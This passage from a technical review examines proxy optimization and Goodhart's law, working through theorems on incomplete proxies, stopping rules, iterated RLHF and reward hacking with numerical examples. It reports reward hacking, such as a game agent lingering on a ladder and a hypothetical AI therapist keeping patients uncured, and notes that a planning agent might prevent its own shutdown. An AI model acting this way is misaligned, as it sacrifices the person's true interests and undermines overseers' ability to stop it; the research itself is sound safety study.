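How much the person gains depends on the unused resources. In the recommender example with floors at zero, suppose the platform starts with 1 unit each of ad revenue and engagement quality and 5 each of diversity and well-being. If diversity and well-being are frozen, the agent can raise the other two to 5 each, the best possible state, with a utility of 20. Without the freeze, utility ended at 14.14. But if diversity and well-being start at 7 each, the starting state already uses the whole budget, and the agent can't improve anything while they are frozen.

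Freezing also doesn't correct bad weights within the proxy. If the platform has 5 of each attribute and the proxy gives engagement quality a tenth of its proper weight, the agent trades engagement quality for revenue and lowers true utility from 20 to 17.7, even though diversity and well-being stay fixed.

Even a slightly imperfect freeze can leave a person worse off. For someone who starts at (4, 1), where beauty is scarce, a perfect freeze raises true utility from 5 to 5.17. If beauty (y) falls by 0.2, true utility ends slightly below 5. From (1, 4), the same fall helps, because beauty is plentiful there and happiness is worth more per unit of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone. Researchers have tried to approximate this by limiting how much an agent changes the world as a whole.

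### Efficient agents

In the interactive version of the model, the person looks at the world at regular intervals. Each time, they can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off, and the agent always complies.

Proposition 3 shows that this isn't enough if the person wants a guarantee against the worst possible agent. The best policy is then to switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of zero. Starting from (1, 4), the worst agent could lower y to −10 while raising x by only a millionth, all before the person first checks on it. This counts as progress because the proxy score rises, but true utility falls to about −9 and most of the budget goes unused.

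Few real systems would do so much damage for so little gain, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider efficient agents, which lower an attribute outside the proxy only to raise one in it. Formally, an efficient agent moves to a state only if no other possible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. From (1, 4), an efficient agent first spends the 2 unused units on x, then lowers y only as far as each further increase in x requires.

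Efficiency alone doesn't prevent the disaster. An efficient agent that pursues x to the end still takes y to its floor.

### Why small steps help

By Theorem 3, an efficient agent that stays close enough to the starting state can't raise the proxy without also raising true utility, provided the proxy meets two conditions. It covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those that give the person the most utility per unit of resources, and it values them as true utility does with everything else held at its present level.

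To see why, suppose the agent frees D units of resources by lowering unmentioned attributes. Since it is efficient, it spends at least D units on attributes in the proxy. Let p be the lowest sensitivity among the proxy attributes and q the highest among the unmentioned ones. True utility then rises by at least about

(p − q) · D,

which is positive because p is greater than q. If D is zero, the unmentioned attributes haven't moved, and true utility gains exactly what the proxy does. The sensitivities change as the world changes, but they change continuously, so p stays above q for some distance. At (2, 4), for instance, x has a sensitivity of 0.36 and y has one of 0.09, so a small amount of resources moved from beauty to happiness gains the person four times what it loses them.

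The published proof has a gap when the proxy covers several attributes, because one of its inequalities holds only if none of those attributes decreases. Suppose two proxy attributes have sensitivities of 10 and 2, and an attribute outside the proxy has a sensitivity of 1. An agent could take one unit of resources from the first proxy attribute and five from the omitted attribute, and spend all six on the second proxy attribute. The proxy would rise by 2, but true utility would fall by 3.

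But an efficient agent never does this, because it could get the same gain of 2 by moving one unit from the unmentioned attribute to the second proxy attribute, which disturbs the world less. In general, an efficient agent never lowers a more sensitive proxy attribute to raise a less sensitive one. With that step added, the bound above holds for any number of proxy attributes, and the theorem is correct.

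The theorem compares each state only with the starting state, so it doesn't determine when to stop. In the running example, true utility stays above 5 until beauty falls below 0.81, but it is best to stop much earlier, when beauty is 3.32.

### How fast may the agent move?

Under Proposition 4, the person updates the proxy at each check to cover the attributes that are most sensitive at that moment. True utility is then certain to improve as long as the agent can't leave the neighbourhood from Theorem 3 between checks. The farthest it can travel in that time is its top speed multiplied by the interval, so if the person checks half as often, the agent's top speed must be halved to keep the guarantee.

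This speed has to include how fast the unmeasured attributes change. When x rises from 4 to 4.3 in the running example, y drops from 2 to −1.73 and true utility drops from 6 to 2.57.

The steps also have to shrink as the sensitivities approach each other. Suppose the person checks each time the proxy attribute has risen by half a unit. Starting from (1, 4), the agent raises x to 3.5, where true utility is 6.62 and beauty, y, has become the more sensitive attribute. The person then switches the proxy to y, the agent raises it by half a unit, and true utility falls to 6.57.

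With more attributes, the process can also stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the example has a third attribute z, so that true utility is x + y + z and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 30. Suppose also that x, y and z use 8, 8 and 14 units of resources, and that the proxy can cover only one of them. Theorem 3 gives no guarantee here because x and y are equally sensitive. An agent that pursues x might take resources from y instead of z, which would hurt the person.

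### Pairing the most and least sensitive attributes

Combining both methods avoids the stall (Proposition 5). Each time the person looks, they build a proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps all the others frozen. Resources therefore move from the attribute where they do the least good to the one where they do the most.

| Trade | Resources used by x, y and z | True utility |
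|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 8, 14 | 9.807 |
| Between x and z | 11, 8, 11 | 9.919 |
| Between y and z | 11, 9.5, 9.5 | 9.955 |
| Between x and z | 10.25, 9.5, 10.25 | 9.963 |
| In the limit | 10, 10, 10 | 9.966 |

The process settles only when all the sensitivities are equal and the budget is fully used. No small change can then help the person, and because utility is concave and the constraint is convex, this means the state is the best possible.

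The published proof doesn't account for attributes at their floors. Suppose x is 2, y is 4, and z is at its floor of zero, where it uses 1 of 21 units. Each unit of z is worth only a hundredth as much as a unit of x or y. The agent can't lower z, which is the least sensitive attribute, and the freeze protects y. So nothing changes, and x + y stays at 6 although 6.64 is possible. The rule works again if the person ignores attributes at their floors when choosing the least sensitive one.

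### What would the person have to know?

Neth objects that these results assume away the reason for using a proxy. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so the person must be able to measure all of them. Choosing the right ones requires knowing how true utility changes with each attribute, which is at least as hard. The agent also has to keep things constant even when nobody can measure them.

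These objections are strongest against Proposition 5. Proposition 4 can require much less. In the running example, beauty never enters the proxy. The person only has to notice when a bit of the budget would do more good if spent on beauty, and people often make such judgements without a scale. A hospital manager may well know that another hour of clinic time would help follow-up patients more than new ones. But someone has to monitor the follow-up patients, and if the proxy covers several attributes, the person also has to know how to weigh them against each other.

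Neth also objects that Proposition 5 relies on the compactness condition, which excludes any utility function with a lower limit. The objection is less serious than it sounds, because applying the sigmoid to the person's utility gives it a lower limit without changing the result. The sigmoid multiplies every slope of U at a given state by the same positive factor, so the sensitivities keep their order. The person would choose the same pairs, and the agent would end at the same best state.

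### Stopping once things get worse

Neth suggests a more modest policy, which he calls chill optimization. The person builds the best proxy they can, lets the agent pursue it, and stops it as soon as true utility starts to fall. They then look for a better proxy and try again. The person only has to sense whether things are getting better or worse, but the policy doesn't guarantee that they reach the best state or even gain.

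One problem is that the person may hear of the decline late. Suppose an efficient agent has used up the spare resources and lowers y by one unit a day. If the person hears of the decline at once, they stop the agent at the peak of 6.64. If they hear a day late, they stop it at 6.23, and if they hear two days late, at 5.45. After a delay of three days, they are at 4.55, worse off than if they had never switched the agent on.

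The person also has to work out why things are getting worse. A natural disaster might lower true utility while the agent is doing good, and the person would then stop a helpful agent. An unrelated improvement could also hide the harm caused by optimizing the proxy.

The agent also has to accept being stopped. In the 2020 model, the off switch always works. But an agent that stops at (3.32, 3.32) gives up another unit of x, so an agent that could plan ahead would have a reason to prevent the shutdown. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks getting an agent to accept shutdown is probably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state, which seems right if the alternative is Proposition 5.

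### Stopping with a known margin of error

A person who can't observe true utility at all may still know roughly how wrong the proxy is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) turns that knowledge into a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is linear in these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the proxy's error is the angle between its direction and the true reward's.

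An agent that moves in the proxy's direction eventually reaches the boundary of what is achievable and then moves along it, where the proxy rises more and more slowly per unit of distance. If the angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's is at most θ, the agent should stop when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate from moving straight in the proxy's direction. Beyond that point, the agent would be lowering some reward function that could be the true one.

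The same geometry works in the two-attribute example. The proxy x points straight to the right and the true utility x + y points diagonally upwards, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. From (1, 4), the rule gives these results:

| Assumed limit on the angle | Where the agent stops | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | (2, 4) | 6.00 |
| 60° | (2.87, 3.66) | 6.54 |
| 45° (correct) | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
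| 20° | (3.87, 2.42) | 6.29 |
| 5° | (4.20, 0.69) | 4.89 |
| 0° | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 |

Someone with the correct limit stops at exactly the best state. The most cautious limit, 90 degrees, has the same effect as freezing beauty. The person loses at most 0.64 here by being too cautious, but can lose more than 12 by trusting the proxy too much. The rule also requires the person to track changes in beauty, because they count toward the distance moved. Karwowski and colleagues instead define distance as a change in the agent's own behaviour, which is easier to record.

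In tests on small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases without the early-stopping rule. With the rule, this never happened, but stopping early lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed limit is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no rule.

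### Can a developer tell when to stop?

Recent work suggests that stopping training works well if there is an independent check on quality. *EvalStop* (2026) uses simulated runs to compare rules for when to end training on a shared computing platform. When a rule based on an outside evaluation stopped a run, it was right 98.3 percent of the time, and it interrupted only 1.5 percent of the healthy runs. A rule based on the training loss leveling off caught 38.3 percent of the bad runs and interrupted 24.7 percent of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut off 64.5 percent of the healthy runs.

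The proxy's own curve can sometimes show when to stop optimizing. In a toy calculation in *Critical-State RL* (2026), true reward peaks at 0.565 after 10 steps and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy keeps rising. Stopping based on noisy measurements of true reward gives 0.560 on average, and stopping when the proxy levels off gives 0.547. The second rule does almost as well because the proxy flattens soon after true reward peaks and the harm builds up slowly. In the two-attribute example, where harm builds up much faster than the proxy rises, a similar rule stopped the agent only after true utility had fallen below zero.

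Another method is to measure true quality once and use the result to decide how hard to optimize from then on. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for systems that generate several answers and choose among them by proxy score. Its algorithm calculates the point at which more optimization starts to lower true reward, but calibrating it requires samples of the true reward. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that commercial systems rarely have an evaluator that is both available during monitoring and good enough to count as the truth. It recommends having experts label a fixed set of examples after each release to check whether the proxy still tracks quality. This is close to Neth's policy and has the same problem with delay.

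A fall in quality may also be temporary. Suppose a system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If wrong answers score higher on average but the scores of right answers vary more, quality first falls as N grows and then recovers, because the very highest scores go to right answers. In that case, stopping at the first decline would be a mistake. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that this is rare with real reward models. Stopping could do harm on only 0.4 percent of problems, while a cautious stopping rule could still catch 57 percent of the cases in which the system might be exploiting the proxy. In the two-attribute example, quality does not recover along an efficient agent's path, since the extra assumptions guarantee a single peak.

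### Does updating the objective work in practice?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest experiment to Proposition 4 in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small language model against a reward model, collected new preferences about its latest answers, retrained the reward model and repeated this for four rounds. A much larger reward model stood in for the true preferences, so they could measure true reward throughout. Their proxy was an imperfect learned score and didn't leave out a named attribute, so the experiment tests the idea of updating the proxy more than the theorem itself.

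Updating helped a great deal. In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the model moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tested. The best results came from training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarting the language model from its original state in each round.

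The 2020 model assumes that the agent can reverse its changes. In the two-attribute example, a person who notices too late that beauty has fallen can switch the proxy to y, and the agent will move back along the arc. But when Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest language model instead of restarting, a better reward model couldn't undo the damage. Average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because the long optimization had left the language model with too little variety in its answers to learn from. Developers can solve this problem by restarting from a saved copy of the original model, but they can't restore a river or a hospital's patients that way.

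Other work updates objectives in more targeted ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a human-written reward function and learns a correction to it from human preferences. After two updates, this method outperformed every alternative in all test environments except a traffic simulation, where it tied with one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a research system called DR Tulu, which adds new negative rules during training as the model finds ways to exploit the old ones. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) retrains the generator of the scoring criteria when the scores stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones. These methods all depend on a person or another model detecting what the current objective misses, so they are least likely to help with an attribute that nobody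 monitors.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. If a person's preferences change at most K times, an agent that never learns from feedback on its actions can have expected losses that grow in proportion to time. An agent that updates after its first error following each change makes at most a fixed multiple of K mistakes. But the proof assumes that feedback on an error identifies the right action, which it may not do when the error involves an unmentioned attribute.

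*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows in a different model that limited optimization of a poor proxy can beat doing nothing. It also suggests continually updating the proxy to reduce risk without limiting what an agent can do, but leaves open when this would avert a catastrophe.

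## Do theorems with other assumptions reach the same conclusion?

Other theorems also show that optimizing a faulty proxy can go badly, but most prove less than unlimited loss. How bad the outcome gets depends largely on whether true value has a lower limit in the model and whether the proxy's errors are worst where true value is low.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied this problem first, to explain wages. In the standard theory, pay that depends on results makes people work harder but also exposes them to bad luck, so a good contract balances the two. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, observed that this theory couldn't explain why so many employment contracts fix a wage. Their explanation starts from the observation that most jobs involve several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure.

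In their model, an employee divides effort among tasks, and more effort on one task makes effort on the others more tiring. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. A bigger bonus makes the employee work harder overall but draws effort away from the tasks that earn no bonus.

Take a teacher who is content to work 8 hours a day for a fixed wage. The hours can go to test preparation or to encouraging curiosity, and the pupils benefit by the square root of the product of the two. On a fixed wage, the teacher doesn't mind how the day is divided and follows the school's wishes, so each task gets 4 hours and the benefit is 4. Now the school adds a bonus of £2 for each hour of test preparation. The teacher works longer, say 10 hours, but spends all of them on test preparation, and the benefit falls to zero. A bonus of a penny would have had the same effect. (If the teacher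 also enjoyed encouraging curiosity, the shift would be gradual.)

The remedy is to weaken the bonus or remove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to incentive pay. An employer can also split the job, so that some people do the measured tasks for a bonus and others do the unmeasured ones for a fixed wage.

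The teacher makes the same trade as the agent in the 2020 model, with hours as the shared resource. But the teacher can't spend less than zero hours on a task, so the loss has a limit. The remedy also relies on the teacher's willingness to do useful work without a bonus. An agent in the 2020 model has no motive besides its proxy, so multiplying that proxy by a tenth wouldn't change which state scores highest.

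### An AI agent with mixed motives

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to AI agents that partly share the designer's aims. (Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what its designer wanted.) They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions, none of which can go below zero.
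2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite amount of effort to divide.
5. With T tools, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

They chose axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny. Their main result, Proposition 1, needs only the first four, but it also needs some assumptions that one can easily deny. Each quality must depend only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The agent must also act as if it maximized a weighted sum of the qualities, in which quality i has the weight

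λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w_i if not.

Here w_i is the quality's true weight, r_i is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. According to Proposition 1, the agent never puts more than the optimal effort into a quality the evaluation omits, it divides its effort suboptimally, and the designer gets less total value than possible. This happens because the omitted qualities have the lowest weights relative to their true weights, so the agent moves effort away from them.

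Suppose there are 100 units of effort and two equally valued qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation rewards only one quality, with a weight of 1.

| λ | Effort on the rewarded quality | Effort on the other | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 100 | Close to 0 | Close to 10 |

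An agent that is half driven by the evaluation loses the designer about 5 percent of the possible quality, and no value of λ can lose more than 29 percent. The possible pairs of qualities form the same quarter circle as in the restaurant example, because their squares can add up to at most 100 and neither quality can go below zero. The agent's proxy is complete but badly weighted, since its objective gives the unrewarded quality a weight of 1 − λ.

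λ has little meaning without the evaluation's weights. If the evaluation gives its one quality a weight of 10, an agent with λ = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with λ = 0.91 and a weight of 1, and total quality is 10.86 in both cases. Someone who only watches the agent can't tell the two apart.

Proposition 1 also has exceptions. Suppose each quality equals the logarithm of 1 plus the effort spent on it, there is one unit of effort, and the covered quality matters ten times as much as the omitted one. The best plan is then to spend all the effort on the covered quality. The agent does the same, so the strict loss disappears. This contradicts Wang and Huang's argument that cases where a quality gets no effort only strengthen their conclusions. The proposition holds in full if the benefit per unit of added effort grows without limit as the effort on a quality approaches zero, as it does with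 square roots.

They propose a distortion index, the agent's weight on a quality divided by the true weight. Designers could estimate it before deployment, and an index below 1 is supposed to mean that the quality will get too little effort. This is wrong for qualities the evaluation covers. If the evaluation's weight in the example is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the rewarded quality has an index of 0.9 but gets 76 units of effort instead of 50. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

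### Does the distortion grow with the number of tools?

Wang and Huang also claim that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents acquire more tools. The first part of the argument is sound. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. A team that can evaluate 5 qualities per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. As long as the team's budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage tends to zero.

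The paper's last step is that lower coverage means more distortion, for which it cites Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 only compares the agent with the ideal, not agents under different evaluations, and the claim can be false. Suppose there are many equally valued qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ = 0.5. If the evaluation covers a share k of the qualities and gives each of those a weight of 1, total quality is (1 + k)/√(1 + 3k) of the best possible. The middle column shows the resulting losses.

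| Share of qualities covered | Loss if each covered quality has a weight of 1 | Loss if the covered qualities share a fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

When the evaluation covers very few qualities, they can't draw much effort away from the others, so the relative loss shrinks. In the last column, however, the evaluation's total weight equals the total of the true weights no matter how few qualities it covers. As coverage falls, each covered quality gets more weight and draws more effort, and the loss grows towards 100 percent. The axioms don't specify how strongly a narrow evaluation draws effort, so the claim needs a further assumption about this. The second case seems closer to training on a single overall score, but even there the designer can't lose more than everything the agent could have produced.

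A single score for the agent's whole performance can depend on every quality, as true utility does. Wang and Huang argue that such a score doesn't avoid the problem because it covers only one dimension, however complex the evaluator is. But whether it avoids the problem depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much.

They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to spend effort making its work harder to evaluate, which would reduce coverage. They have only a partial analysis of this.

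### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

Statistical versions of the problem treat the proxy as true value plus an error, with no budget or list of attributes. The question is how good the options with very high proxy scores are. A high score can come from high value or from a large positive error, so the answer depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

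In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study language models trained on a learned reward. Developers usually penalize the trained model for moving away from the original, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. They hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward's errors very much.

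The theorem shows that this hope fails if the errors are heavy-tailed enough to make the proxy reward heavy-tailed too. Models can then have an average proxy reward as high as one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If true value is light-tailed, the average true value of such models approaches a level no higher than the original model's.

Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The original model then produces errors above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. If the trained model produces them once in a thousand, the average error rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.02. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same 15 and the KL divergence is just 0.0003. With a light tail, where the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same two changes each raise the average error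 by about 10, but the KL divergence is also about 10 both times.

Despite its name, "catastrophic Goodhart" leaves the person roughly where they started. The model behaves normally almost all the time, and the training has achieved nothing. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues point out that ordinary training may well produce different ones.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, true value can grow without limit as the penalty weakens. As in the example of the careless and careful approaches, the best model under a penalty of strength β multiplies each output's probability by e^(proxy/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Since the proxy is value plus error, this factor is the product of e^(value/β) and e^(error/β). If value and error are independent, the error factor cancels in the rescaling, and true value rises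 as it would with a perfect proxy. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of e^(error/β) is infinite, so the rescaling is impossible and no best model exists.

Independence is essential here. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then almost always come from lucky errors on mediocre outputs, so average true value can't rise above 1, however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better outputs within that range need less luck.)

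Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for texts with extreme rewards. If a model produced the highest-reward text they found in 1 percent of its outputs, its KL divergence would be about 13, but its reward would rise by less than 0.03. Other researchers had already seen quality fall when models optimize rewards too hard, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value causes this, not heavy tails.

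### When the errors are worst where value is low

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that optimizing a proxy can be much worse than not optimizing at all when the proxy's error depends on true value. If the error is instead independent and follows a power law, and true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, stricter selection by the proxy first raises average true value and then lowers it back to its level without selection. The paper's rough rule for such errors is that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with true value is safe only for choosing the top 14 percent of options or more. Choosing the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

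They then let the error depend on true value and prove that average true value can fall without limit. In their example, true value is never above zero, and the lower it is, the heavier the error's tail. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so testing the proxy's average accuracy would reveal nothing unusual. But the highest scores increasingly come from the worst options, because their errors have the heaviest tails.

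This is the closest statistical counterpart to Theorem 2, and it is stronger in one way: the loss is unlimited within a single problem, without a series of ever lower floors. But average true value falls extremely slowly as the score rises. By a rough calculation, if the error varies about as much as true value, options that score above a million have an average true value between −3 and −4, compared with −1 for all options. Fewer than one option in a billion billion scores that high.

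Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence between value and error. In the first case, which they call benign, value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error. Stricter selection then raises true value without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and value among the selected options tends to zero. In the second case, true value can't go below zero, and options with low value tend to have large errors. Stricter selection then pushes average true value down toward zero, its minimum. With one choice of settings, the average drops from 1 among all options to about 0.003 among those that score above 20 on the proxy.

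In this case, a lighter tail makes true value fall faster, so heavy tails are not always more dangerous. The danger also depends on which options have the large errors.

The statistical results also apply to incomplete proxies. In the two-attribute example, the proxy is happiness, x, and true utility is x + y, where y is beauty. The error is therefore −y, and the proxy overrates a state exactly when beauty is low. Suppose happiness and beauty are jointly normal among the available options. If beauty falls on average by less than one unit for each extra unit of happiness, choosing options with ever higher happiness raises true utility without limit. If beauty falls by more than one unit, the same selection lowers true utility without limit, even though none of the variables has a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result excludes this second case by requiring true utility to vary more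 than the error.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these theorems to argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. It acknowledges that the proofs cover only specific distributions, but considers the harmful case a "plausible default" because a proxy leaves many dimensions unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. But the number of dimensions doesn't support this conclusion, because a sum of any finite number of light-tailed errors is itself light-tailed, whether or not they are independent. Competition for shared resources would support it, because it is a reason to think that the proxy's errors are worst where true value is lowest. That argument comes from the 2020 model, though, and not from the theorems about tails.

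### How much information does a safe proxy need?

A proxy can also fail because it contains too little information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues imagine a designer who must specify a reward for every possible outcome before knowing which outcomes the agent can bring about. The agent then learns how the world works and maximizes that reward.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the value of behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes, such as a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the value of competently maximizing a random objective, which could mean rearranging the whole world for no good reason. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines. True reward always lies between −1 and 1, so the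 shortfall in such a catastrophe is limited.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about true reward to reach the threshold V†:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, q).

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q. The value q is the average true reward from maximizing a random objective, plus half its standard deviation. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution and are unrelated to what the agent can achieve.

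To see where the factor 1/p comes from, suppose someone sorts all outcomes at random into 1/p groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. The designer doesn't know in advance which group it will be, so the proxy has to be right about the top outcome in most of the groups, and getting each one right takes some information.

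In a simplified version, where every outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), q is the share of safe outcomes. With 1 percent of outcomes safe, a threshold of 0.5 and a p of one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a lot to write by hand but small for a training set. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because they assume that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. It would take that much only if a random outcome were about as likely to be safe as a coin is to land heads trillions of times in a row.

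The most questionable assumption is that the rewards are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In the 2020 model, true utility is a continuous function of a few attributes, and a little information can help a lot. For example, a rough weight on beauty prevented most of the loss. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that sharing rewards hardly helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if the groups are broad enough that the agent can nearly always reach most of them, p is close to 1 and the bound becomes tiny.

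The same model explains why a constrained agent can do better. Theorem 3 covers an agent whose choice of policy may move only a limited distance, in KL divergence, from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. With very light optimization, the agent slightly favours policies that score well on the proxy. Average true value then changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true value among ordinary policies, and even a few bits of information can make this covariance positive. Stronger optimization would favour the rare policies with extreme scores, for which the proxy may be badly wrong, as happened with the two trains. The theorem guarantees that, for any information limit, some proxy within that limit does better than uninformed behaviour under some amount of optimization, but it gives no method for finding that proxy or amount.

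### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can also contain plenty of information and be nearly right, and still lead to the worst outcome, if it gives some credit for a step that matters only because of where it leads. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues make "nearly right" precise. Each state has a true reward and a long-run value, which also counts the rewards the person can expect afterwards. A proxy conflates the two to a degree β if, up to a change of scale and zero point, it equals

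(1 − β) × true reward + β × long-run value.

Their theorem concerns the three-state example described earlier, in which the agent passes through an unpleasant state to reach a valuable goal and then has to wait a long time. It shows that for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, the agent stays in the unpleasant state forever if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. This is the worst outcome for the person.

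With a goal worth 100 and an average wait of 100 moments, the agent still does what the person wanted at 2 percent conflation, but not at slightly more. The unpleasant state has a true reward of −1, but its long-run value is about 97 points above that of the waiting state because the goal is one step away. Just over 2 percent conflation therefore raises its proxy reward to about 0.99, and the agent does better by staying there than by going on to the goal.

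This proxy includes every attribute and has no extreme errors. But time is the scarce resource, and the agent can spend all of it in the unpleasant state, so a small error in that state's reward counts at every moment.

Something similar has happened in practice, though only in a video game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback, which gave credit for being near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its reward comes from short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion, it could keep producing these periods without ever curing the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming.

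Designers can give credit for progress without this effect. A standard method rewards each move towards the goal and takes away the same amount for each move back. Standing still earns nothing extra, and the added rewards around any loop sum to zero, so the best behaviour doesn't change. In the three-state example, the agent would get −1 for every moment it stayed in the unpleasant state, so it would move on. This method requires the designer to know which rewards are for progress, and a system that learns from people's choices often can't identify them.

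### The results side by side

Only two of the results below allow unlimited loss, and both require true value to have no lower limit, or at least a lower limit that can be arbitrarily low.

| Result | Main assumptions | How bad it gets | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Shared resources, the compactness condition, full optimization of an incomplete proxy | Below any chosen level, if a floor is low enough | Freezing unmentioned attributes, or stopping in time |
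| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Effort shared between measured and unmeasured tasks | Neglect of unmeasured tasks, at worst complete | Weaker bonuses, or separate jobs |
| Wang and Huang | Diminishing returns, and an agent partly driven by a narrow evaluation | Less than the best, but never below zero | An evaluation with the right weights on everything |
| Kwa and colleagues | Heavy-tailed error, light-tailed true value | No better than the original model | Light-tailed errors independent of true value |
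| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Errors with the heaviest tails where true value is lowest | Falls without limit, very slowly | Less strict selection |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Heavy-tailed errors, largest where true value is near zero | Falls to zero, the minimum | Normal distributions in which value varies more than error |
| Marklund and colleagues, on information | Unrelated rewards for different outcomes, few of them attainable | Worse than uninformed behaviour | Values that generalize across outcomes, or limited optimization |
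| Marklund and colleagues, on means and ends | A goal that is hard to revisit, and a means where the agent can linger | The lowest possible average in the example | Rewards for progress that the agent loses when it goes back |
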